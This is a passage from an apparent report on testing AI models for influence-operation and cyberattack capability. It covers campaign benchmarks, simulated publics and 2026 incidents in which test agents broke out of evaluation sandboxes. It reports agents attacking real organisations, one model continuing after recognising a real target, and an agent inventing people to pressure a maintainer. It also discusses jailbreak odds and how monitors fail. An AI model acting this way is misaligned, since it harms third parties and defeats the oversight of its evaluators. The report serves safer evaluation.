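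Olejnik also suggests that platforms could detect AI personas because they are too consistent. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare their consistency with that of real people's accounts.

### Anthropic's tests of whole campaigns

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes the company's first test of whether models can plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested models without safeguards to measure their capability, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks.

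*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises the test from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on its evaluations of the model. The test had two scenarios with 70 success criteria each. In one, the model had to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, it had to find and inflame divisions between demographic groups. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second, while Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Since Opus 4.6 also exceeded 50% in one scenario, Anthropic's "more than half" probably refers to the average of the two, which is 50.8% for Mythos Preview and 44.1% for Opus 4.6.

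Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction. The model couldn't manage personas and networks of accounts effectively by itself, coordinate the delivery of content, or manipulate people at scale. This list is more informative than the percentages because it shows which tasks propagandists would still have to do themselves.

By July, Anthropic had made the test more demanding. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model works on several simulated social media platforms, with tools for acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results. It has to run a campaign lasting several weeks, find phone numbers and email addresses for new accounts, and cope with bans and posting limits. The operator may change the campaign's objective partway through. The test has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the platforms and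 the length of the campaign.

Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, using versions of its models with reduced training to refuse harmful requests. It reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32 points:

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
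| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Opus 5 earned 73% of the points in one scenario and 81% in the other, yet Anthropic judged it "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". The scores and the judgment could both be right, because a model can earn most of the points and still fail at a step the campaign depends on, such as replacing banned accounts. But the system card gives only total scores and no pass mark, so readers can't check this explanation. Publishing a score for each task would let them do so.

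The card also doesn't report how much the eight runs varied, so the half-point difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on voter suppression doesn't show that either model is better. The July scores aren't comparable with the April percentages because Anthropic changed both the environment and the scoring.

The fully trained versions of these models refused both scenarios. Anthropic tests the models' safeguards separately from their ability to run a campaign, using 120 simulated election conversations in which a user gradually escalates towards something Anthropic's rules forbid. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of them.

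### IO Factory's simulated public

Anthropic's test measures how well a model carries out a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues also tried to represent a campaign's effect on public opinion. Their main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians, each with a persona and a place in a network of followers. In the active runs, a manager agent privately guided 1,000 agents that posted propaganda. The baseline runs were the same except that they had no propagandists or manager.

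The researchers gave each civilian a number from 0 to 10 for each belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model judged its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and a fixed formula then updated the number:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × individual weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

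The campaign's effect is called directional lift. It is the average change in the active run minus the average change in the baseline run, and it is positive when the difference is in the direction the propagandists wanted. Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the lift was 0.13 points for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions. All three were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

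The statistically significant result shows that the propagandists reliably changed the numbers in the simulation, but not that they would change real people's minds. The researchers chose the update rate, which multiplies every change in belief, before the run. Doubling it would roughly double the lift, unless beliefs reached the end of the scale or the changes altered what civilians did next. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on an assumption, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without testing that assumption.

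Other details make the simulated public a doubtful stand-in for a real one. In the runs about public institutions, 90.4% of processed exposures changed a civilian's belief, whereas real people surely ignore more than one political post in ten. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction involving a propagandist, but the simulation had one propagandist for every ten civilians. At that ratio, a campaign in a city of a million people would need 100,000 accounts.

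The same model, Gemma 4 31B, designed the narratives, wrote the posts, chose the civilians' actions and judged how persuasive the posts were. If Gemma is biased towards a certain kind of argument, it may both write that kind and rate it highly.

Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". They present IO Factory as a way to make assumptions explicit and trace each change in belief back to a post, and it does this well. A researcher can see whether a campaign failed because nobody saw the posts, because the posts were irrelevant or because nobody trusted the source. But IO Factory can't measure how well agents coordinate, because its coordination score was 1.000 in every active run.

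### Models as an audience

Language models can influence one another, but they don't necessarily respond as people do. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to influence another in five work settings, including code review, scheduling and research. They instructed the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, then compared the results with runs without that instruction.

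In the three settings where the second agent had to approve or reject a proposal, deception raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, persuasion by 19 and coercion by 6. Part of each increase may come from repeated attempts, because the influencing agent could try again after a rejection and the baseline agent couldn't. The persuasion result also doesn't isolate the effect of honest argument, because 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim even though the instructions forbade fabrication.

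The results depended heavily on which model played the target. In the scheduling test, the first agent tried to get a meeting time that suited its own user. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, instructing the first agent to persuade worsened its outcome in five of six pairings, often because the first agent turned down a compromise and ended up with no meeting. With two other models as targets, the instruction improved the outcome in seven of twelve pairings. If changing the target model can reverse an effect on scheduling, evaluators should expect the choice of model to matter in a simulated electorate too.

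Smith and colleagues tested pairs of agents doing office and research work, with no political audience. Their findings are more relevant to a different threat, propaganda aimed at the AI assistants that search and summarise the news for people. A model is the right test subject for that threat because models are what the propaganda is meant to influence.

### Checking a simulated audience against people

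Researchers could test the accuracy of a simulated audience by having it predict the results of human trials. They would give the simulated participants the same starting opinions and messages as the real ones, then compare how the two groups' opinions changed.

Researchers could test the simulation by setting its update rate using half of the messages, then predicting which of the remaining messages persuaded people most. Matching the average effect would prove little, because they could adjust the rate until the averages agreed. The simulation should also reproduce small effects, such as the slight benefit of personalisation in the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. The simulated public's beliefs should not stay changed for months, because the effects on people faded.

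The trials used for checking should be newer than the model's training data, because the model may have read the results of older ones. Researchers should also repeat the simulation with several models and compare the judge's ratings with people's. Jose and colleagues compared their classifiers' judgments with people's and dropped the technique "casting doubt" because the two agreed too little about it.

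Passing all these checks would validate a simulation only for the conditions of the trials, where paid volunteers read what they are given. To check its predictions about reach, researchers would need platform records of how many people saw and replied to posts in real operations. Platforms restrict access to these records, so this may be the hardest part of the validation.

### Reach, trust and platform enforcement

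A message has no effect on people who never see it, and little on people who distrust its source. IO Factory's formula multiplies persuasiveness by trust, so a perfect argument from a source with zero trust has no effect. Suppose a new model makes each message 10% more persuasive, but platforms remove the campaign's accounts twice as fast, halving the number of readers. The campaign would have 45% less effect (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55).

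The main weakness of the Chinese-origin operation that OpenAI described seems to have been its small reach. Developers can also intervene before platforms do. WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built", whereas platforms can detect it once posts are circulating. Developers don't get this early warning if the propagandist runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

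The main reply to this argument is that agents make it cheaper to persist and to tailor messages, so a campaign can tolerate more failures. Olejnik argues that small organisations and even individuals can now run operations that once needed well-funded teams. An operation that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 used more than 100 political personas and tracked each one's activity and views with software. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI Exploited in Global Influence Campaign Using 100+ Fake Political Personas*, Anthropic's researchers considered this patient approach harder to detect than an attempt to go viral, and potentially more effective.

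An agent's cheap labour can partly offset enforcement, because the operator can replace accounts as platforms remove them. If platforms remove fake accounts after 30 days on average, a team that creates two a day will have about 60 active at any time, and one that creates ten a day will have about 300. But even with an agent, the operator still needs phone numbers, email addresses and a reason for strangers to follow the accounts, and an account that lasts only 30 days has little time to earn anyone's trust.

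The reply is convincing about the volume of propaganda, but its claim about influence is unproven. Cheaper accounts don't help if nobody reads them, but they could matter in small communities, where a few patient and friendly accounts may be enough to get people to listen. An uplift study could test the cost argument without simulating public opinion, by counting the staff hours that small teams need to keep a set number of accounts active. Neither Anthropic's published tests nor the four papers measured this.

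### The contrast with cyberattack tests

In a cyber range, an evaluator can check whether the agent recovered the administrator's password by comparing two strings. Software can also check some outcomes of a simulated influence campaign, such as how many accounts are still active, how many posts were published on time and how many days were lost after a ban. It can't measure whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, because the simulation involves no real people.

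Cyber ranges can be unrealistic too (AISI's had no defenders), but they run much of the same software as companies, so an exploit that works in a range will often work on a real machine with the same version and settings. Simulated voters have no such connection to real ones, so evaluators should use simulated campaigns to measure how much of the work an agent can do, and trials with people to estimate its effect on opinion.

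## Keeping the tests contained

An agent in a cyberattack test has its safeguards off and is told to break in, and what works inside a cyber range may also work outside it. The boundary around the test is mainly what separates it from a real attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real organisations.

### The incidents of 2026

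On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated evaluation and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them solve or get around the test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. It recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI concluded that security must improve as models do, both where developers build them and where outsiders test them.

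OpenAI had run the agents without its production filters, but filters on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the attack (Siddik, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, 2026). The filters couldn't distinguish people responding to an intrusion from people planning one.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular. The agents were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake and neither company knew. In the most serious case, the agents reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, 15 real computers ran malicious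 software that the agent had published. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The agents pursued only the task they had been given. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued anyway, so faulty set-up doesn't fully explain the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much wider search that brought the number of cases to four, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

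Irregular's other customers had the same problem. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. Meta had a similar incident, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, without naming the customers. Anthropic, however, describes cases from three different scenarios, which had the open connection in common but can't all be explained by one unlucky choice of name.

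AISI had opened the connection deliberately. In 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, it found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It concluded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but that the deception was more severe than it had expected.

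The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt for the developers' products. The AISI case is evidence against this, because neither developer ran the test, and GitHub, the platform involved, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

### Why the controls failed

The agents' instructions were a poor substitute for a working barrier. Telling Claude that it had no internet access probably made matters worse, because Claude then treated real systems as part of the exercise. AISI had listed some systems as out of scope but had set no rules for using the internet. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.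 Evaluators therefore can't rely on the next model to stop itself.

The test may also have encouraged the agents to look for another way in. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the false impression that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough to prevent this.

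AISI and Anthropic both detected incidents late. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic found the first of its incidents in July, though it dated from April. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is unlikely to reveal such rare events. If 6 runs in 141,006 are affected, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one. Irregular adds that the trouble occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually began hundreds of turns into a run.

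Automatic monitoring has the opposite problem, because much of the legitimate activity in a cyber test looks like an attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of it. If one run in 10,000 were affected, a monitor that caught every affected run and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Checking where an agent is connecting is easier than judging whether its behaviour looks hostile, since a connection to an address outside the range is suspicious whatever the agent is doing.

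### How AISI and Anthropic changed their practice

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several AISI teams worked on this with support from the NCSC. The institute resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, nine weeks after the alert, and described the changes as a first phase.

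AISI used to provide internet access by default in its cyber tests, although its other evaluations already had finer controls. Staff now have to justify granting access. New monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task's scope, and AISI also planned extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI ran its September study of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation, which shows that evaluators can investigate this kind of behaviour without exposing real software projects to it.

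Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It resumed external tests on 31 August with a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape the environment and unexpected internet access. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, when the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test models with reduced safeguards must now isolate their systems, keep the internet off by default, check security before they start and monitor the model throughout.

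### Realism and isolation

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that tests have to resemble the threat they measure as closely as possible. Attackers download tools, read documentation and use online services. An agent that can't do these things during a test may fail a task that it would complete for a real attacker.

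Open access creates a different measurement problem. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. A model's result could therefore depend on which models AISI had tested before it. Open access also makes it easier for an agent to find a published solution, as CAISI saw in its logs.

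An evaluator can choose a set-up between these extremes:

| Network access | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can do the task with the tools supplied | Whether it lacked something an attacker could download | Low, if the isolation holds |
| Copies of tools, documents and online services inside the range | The agent can do the task in a more realistic setting | Whether the copies left out something important | Low, if the isolation holds |
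| A few approved sites, through a monitored gateway | The agent can do the task with those resources | Whether other sites would have helped | Moderate, especially if the agent can post to the sites |
| Open internet | The agent can do the task with whatever it finds online | Whether more time or a better scaffold would have helped | High |

The results of an isolated test are easiest to interpret when the agent succeeds, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy with the internet off. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there is harder to interpret, because internet access might have helped.

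Ava Callegari, whose proposal Diario TI summarises, suggests that evaluators start with simulated networks and targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data, and use external systems only in exceptional cases. This seems the best default, because much of what an agent needs from the internet can be copied into the test environment. Evaluators can also estimate how isolation affects the scores by running the same tasks with and without access to a few approved, read-only sites. If the scores barely differ, there is little reason to open the connection further.

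Some threats depend on contact with strangers, and copied documentation won't help to test those. But the need for realism doesn't justify experimenting on people who haven't agreed to take part. The agent that invented identities to influence a software maintainer was trying to persuade a real person without the consent that persuasion trials get from their participants. An influence-campaign test should therefore use simulated platforms, as Anthropic's does, and the evaluator should make sure that no message can leave them.

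### Before starting, and when to stop

Siddik proposes that evaluators state the scope of a test, list every tool, credential and outgoing connection, and test those connections before the run. NIST and two other US agencies have since published ten voluntary practices, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, which also cover shutdown and recovery. Together with the lessons of the incidents, these suggest the following conditions for starting a test with safeguards off:

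- The developer and the tester have agreed in writing which systems the agent may attack, what internet access it has and which safeguards are off. The agent's instructions match that agreement.
- Someone has tried every route out of the environment since the last change to it, and has checked that no fictional company or web address now belongs to a real one.
- The agent has only the access and credentials it needs, and the credentials are useless elsewhere.
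- Someone has confirmed that the task is solvable within its scope.
- Staff have tested the monitor and the shutdown mechanism by deliberately triggering them.
- A named person can stop the run at any hour, and another is responsible for notifying anyone affected.
- Senior managers have accepted the remaining risk.

AI agents can help with some of these checks. AISI has used leading models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform, and it has published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In another experiment, an agent inside an AISI sandbox worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite countermeasures. The US agencies advise using agents for such checks only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

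A run should stop at once if:

- the agent contacts an address or a person outside the agreed scope, or turns out to have internet access that nobody intended;
- it tries to leave the environment or interfere with the monitoring;
- its reasoning suggests that it has reached a real system;
- it creates an outside account, publishes something or tries to obtain money;
- it finds material left by another run;
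- data leaves the environment without explanation;
- the monitor or the logs stop working.

Some of these will be false alarms, but losing a run does much less harm than an intrusion. The evaluator should report how many runs ended this way, since leaving them out could make the model look less capable or better behaved than it was. After a stop, the US agencies recommend preserving the environment for investigation and checking the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism before restarting any agent.

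### The security that dangerous tests require

Few deployers could meet these conditions. AISI needed several teams, help from the national cyber authority and about two months to restore most of its work. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy projects. A small company that sells a scheduling assistant has no comparable staff and probably has no one monitoring its systems at night.

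That company can still test its finished product with the safeguards on, such as by checking whether the assistant will send manipulative emails to invented contacts. This test would need a closed mail server and fictional data. Developers and specialist evaluators that can demonstrate adequate containment should run the tests of a leading model's full attack capability, whatever else the law requires of deployers.

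Relying on a few specialists means that one mistake can affect many clients, as it did at Irregular. SC Media's commentary recommends that buyers ask whether an evaluator could identify, months later, which of their runs had used a faulty configuration. To do this, the evaluator has to record the exact set-up of every run at the time, including its network settings. Buyers should ask to see such a record before signing a contract.

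## Testing safeguards and deciding on release

A capability test shows what a model can do with its protections off. Before releasing the model, the developer also has to decide whether that capability is dangerous enough to need special protection, whether the protection works, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns these decisions into a procedure:

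1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, they have chosen in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, or asks for deeper study, such as testing by experts.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
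4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Automated tests are better at ruling a capability out than at proving it. A model that fails easy tasks after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities probably can't do hard ones, but a model that passes the tests might still fail against a real target. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, makes the same point and adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule it out.

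### Thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds both mention "hardened" targets, meaning systems with serious protections. The higher one also mentions zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Safeguards against misuse before external release, and security controls during development |
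| Critical | With no human help, find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what protection at this level must include |

No test score translates directly into these definitions. "Many" is not defined as a number, and it is unclear whether a browser with one protection switched off counts as hardened. Two careful evaluators who agree on every result could therefore assign different levels.

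The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to the harm that matters, but it is even harder to test because the evaluator has to estimate what attackers would do with the help. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

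The companies' practices are more alike than their definitions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google reserve the most capable cyber configurations of their models (Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) for customers with separate access.

### Why a propaganda test rarely decides a release

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the categories in its framework. According to Fortune (2025), the company had also said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In principle, a bad enough result in a persuasion test could therefore have stopped a release.

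OpenAI's 2025 framework removed persuasion from the tracked categories because the company believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI also concluded that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, which require a risk of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

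The main objection is that the framework's definition of harm rules out propaganda in advance. If propaganda changed the result of a national election, the harm would be serious even if nobody died and the economy kept growing. The framework also requires a tracked harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and voters usually can't reverse an election result until the next election. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a weaker reason to exclude it, since randomised trials measure persuasion more directly than most cyber tests measure damage.

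OpenAI had a good case for not treating persuasion like a cyberweapon, because there is little evidence of severe harm. The effects of AI conversations fade over months, and many of the operations that developers have caught reached few people. Reach depends on accounts and platforms, which a test of the model can't measure. Monitoring customers is therefore sensible, but it works only while the operator uses the developer's own service. OpenAI had a weaker case for deciding that no persuasion test result could trigger stronger safeguards.

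OpenAI has since added limited coverage of harmful manipulation back to its published rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations and election interference, and its general rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI has three capability tiers for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing models beforehand. A propaganda test could inform a release decision under these rules, but no score would require OpenAI to act.

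Google DeepMind's 2025 framework does set a threshold, which covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. The manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues are relevant to that threshold, though a change of opinion in a paid trial is far from severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy left persuasion out as too poorly understood, but the company still tests whole campaigns. Its judgement that Opus 5 was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation is informative, but doesn't include the score that would have changed the release.

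An evaluator can make a propaganda test matter by agreeing with the developer beforehand on what each result would change. Blocking the release is only one option. For instance, if an agent can keep twenty fictional accounts active for a month despite bans, the developer could limit how many accounts one customer's agents may operate, or have staff review customers who connect the model to posting tools.

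### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High cyber level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Six months later, the question arose of whether Astra had reached the next level.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools and began monitoring all its work as an agent, including in training and tests.

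OpenAI had promised to specify its Critical safeguards in advance, and in 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of having reached it, OpenAI was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber research workloads were still on hold at that point. The pauses show that the threshold affected the company's work. But a developer that writes the standard for a level after a model has reached it has a strong incentive to write one that the model can meet.

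On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. In one ExploitBench task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. This supports the suspicion that memory inflated its perfect score.

The more persuasive evidence came from long laboratory tests on real software, which experts supervised for safety without giving technical guidance. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

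Two successes don't clearly amount to "many" systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was still right to declare the higher level. Declaring it wrongly would restrict legitimate customers unnecessarily for a while, but wrongly keeping the model at High might give criminals a tool that the safeguards weren't designed to contain. AISI's later Zero Energy result was consistent with the rating, though it did not exist when OpenAI had to decide.

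### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards would withstand attempts to get round them. Its cyber jailbreak tests consist of disallowed requests written to overcome the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A person who can try again has better odds than 8.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer would rise quickly:

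| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 25 | 89% | Almost 100% |

On average, someone would need about 12 attempts to get an answer from Astra and between 2 and 3 to get one from Sol. This is a real improvement, but refusals alone wouldn't stop a patient attacker for long.

The calculation may be too pessimistic or too optimistic because the attempts may not be independent, as with repeated attacks on one network. Repeating a refused request might achieve nothing, while an attacker who found a disguise that worked could reuse it, share it with others, and succeed far more than 8.5% of the time.

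The figure also doesn't measure how much harm an answer would enable, since an answer might be wrong or cover only a small part of an attack. It doesn't mean that 8.5% of ordinary harmful requests succeed either, because these prompts were deliberately difficult. The comparison with Sol may also be partly unfair. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which would lower the older models' scores. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which is a good precaution against rewarding memorised refusals.

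OpenAI has a better test for repeated attempts. An attacking model holds a conversation, reads the replies and adjusts its approach. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Evaluators should report the result for several values of *n*, since a single refusal rate doesn't show the difference between an attacker with one try and an attacker with a hundred. They should also say what result they would have considered a failure. OpenAI's framework calls for an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5% without one.

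### What monitoring adds

In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers to examine requests, responses and patterns inside the model while it generates an answer. Staff and automated systems look for abuse afterwards, and Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

Monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success because each refused request may get his account closed. Suppose OpenAI closes the account 20% of the time when a request is refused. With Astra's refusal rate, the attacker would have about a 32% chance of getting one harmful answer before losing the account, compared with about 78% for Sol. With five accounts, his chance against Astra would rise to about 85%. If the attack needed three such answers, he would lose between six and seven accounts on average. How easily he can replace a closed account therefore matters as much as how often the model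 refuses. The 20% is invented, and an evaluator would have to measure the real figure.

The failure rates of two safeguards multiply only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. If a classifier independently missed 10% of the harmful answers that got past Astra's refusals, the share of test requests that succeed would fall from 8.5% to 0.85%. If the same disguise fooled both safeguards, the share could stay close to 8.5%. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to avoid this kind of shared weakness. Testers can check for one by taking the jailbreaks that get past the model's refusals and trying them on the whole system.

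Testing one request at a time would also miss attackers like the espionage group that split its work into legitimate-looking tasks for Claude Code. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers harmful work divided among sessions, accounts and products. A good safeguard test would run a complete simulated campaign split up in this way and record how far it got before the system intervened. The evaluator should also run legitimate security work through the same system to measure false alarms.

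A safeguard's coverage may depend on how the customer connects to the model. Astra has a separate monitor that watches for actions the user didn't authorise. On some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically. Testers should therefore repeat their checks through every product and interface that attackers could use.

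### Restricting access instead of withholding the model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. It judged that the safeguards made the risk of severe harm small enough for release, but gave ordinary customers much less cyber help than the model could provide. At first, a small group of testers had access to the advanced cyber features. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

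The system card shows how much the restrictions block. On tasks that require a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is dangerous, Astra completed 2.4% by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, it completed 7.4% by default and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

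Tiered access lets a developer release a model for programming and research without offering its full attack capability to everyone. Much of the security then depends on vetting. A criminal might steal a trusted customer's account, or a trusted employee might use the model for unapproved work. OpenAI includes both in its threat model. An evaluator should test the vetted tier separately, with a stolen account as one of the scenarios, because the refusal rate for ordinary customers is weak evidence of how the vetted tier handles misuse.

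Safeguards can also get worse from one version to the next. Early tests showed that GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that the company tightened its default limits and acknowledged that the new models were less useful for permitted security work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's plan to offer fewer refusals of cyber requests at launch only to a smaller group approved for another tier, Daybreak Red.

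Cheaper models in the same family need the same tests. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter version, also reached the Critical level. Infobae reports that it succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, compared with 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Restricting only the most expensive model would have left most of this capability unprotected.

A company can still hold a model back when restrictions aren't enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It is better to decide at these reviews than in the week of a launch, when customers are waiting and the company has already spent most of the money.

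### An outside check on public safeguards

Developers usually design and run the safeguard tests they publish. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four public services as a user. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026), covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as they were that spring.

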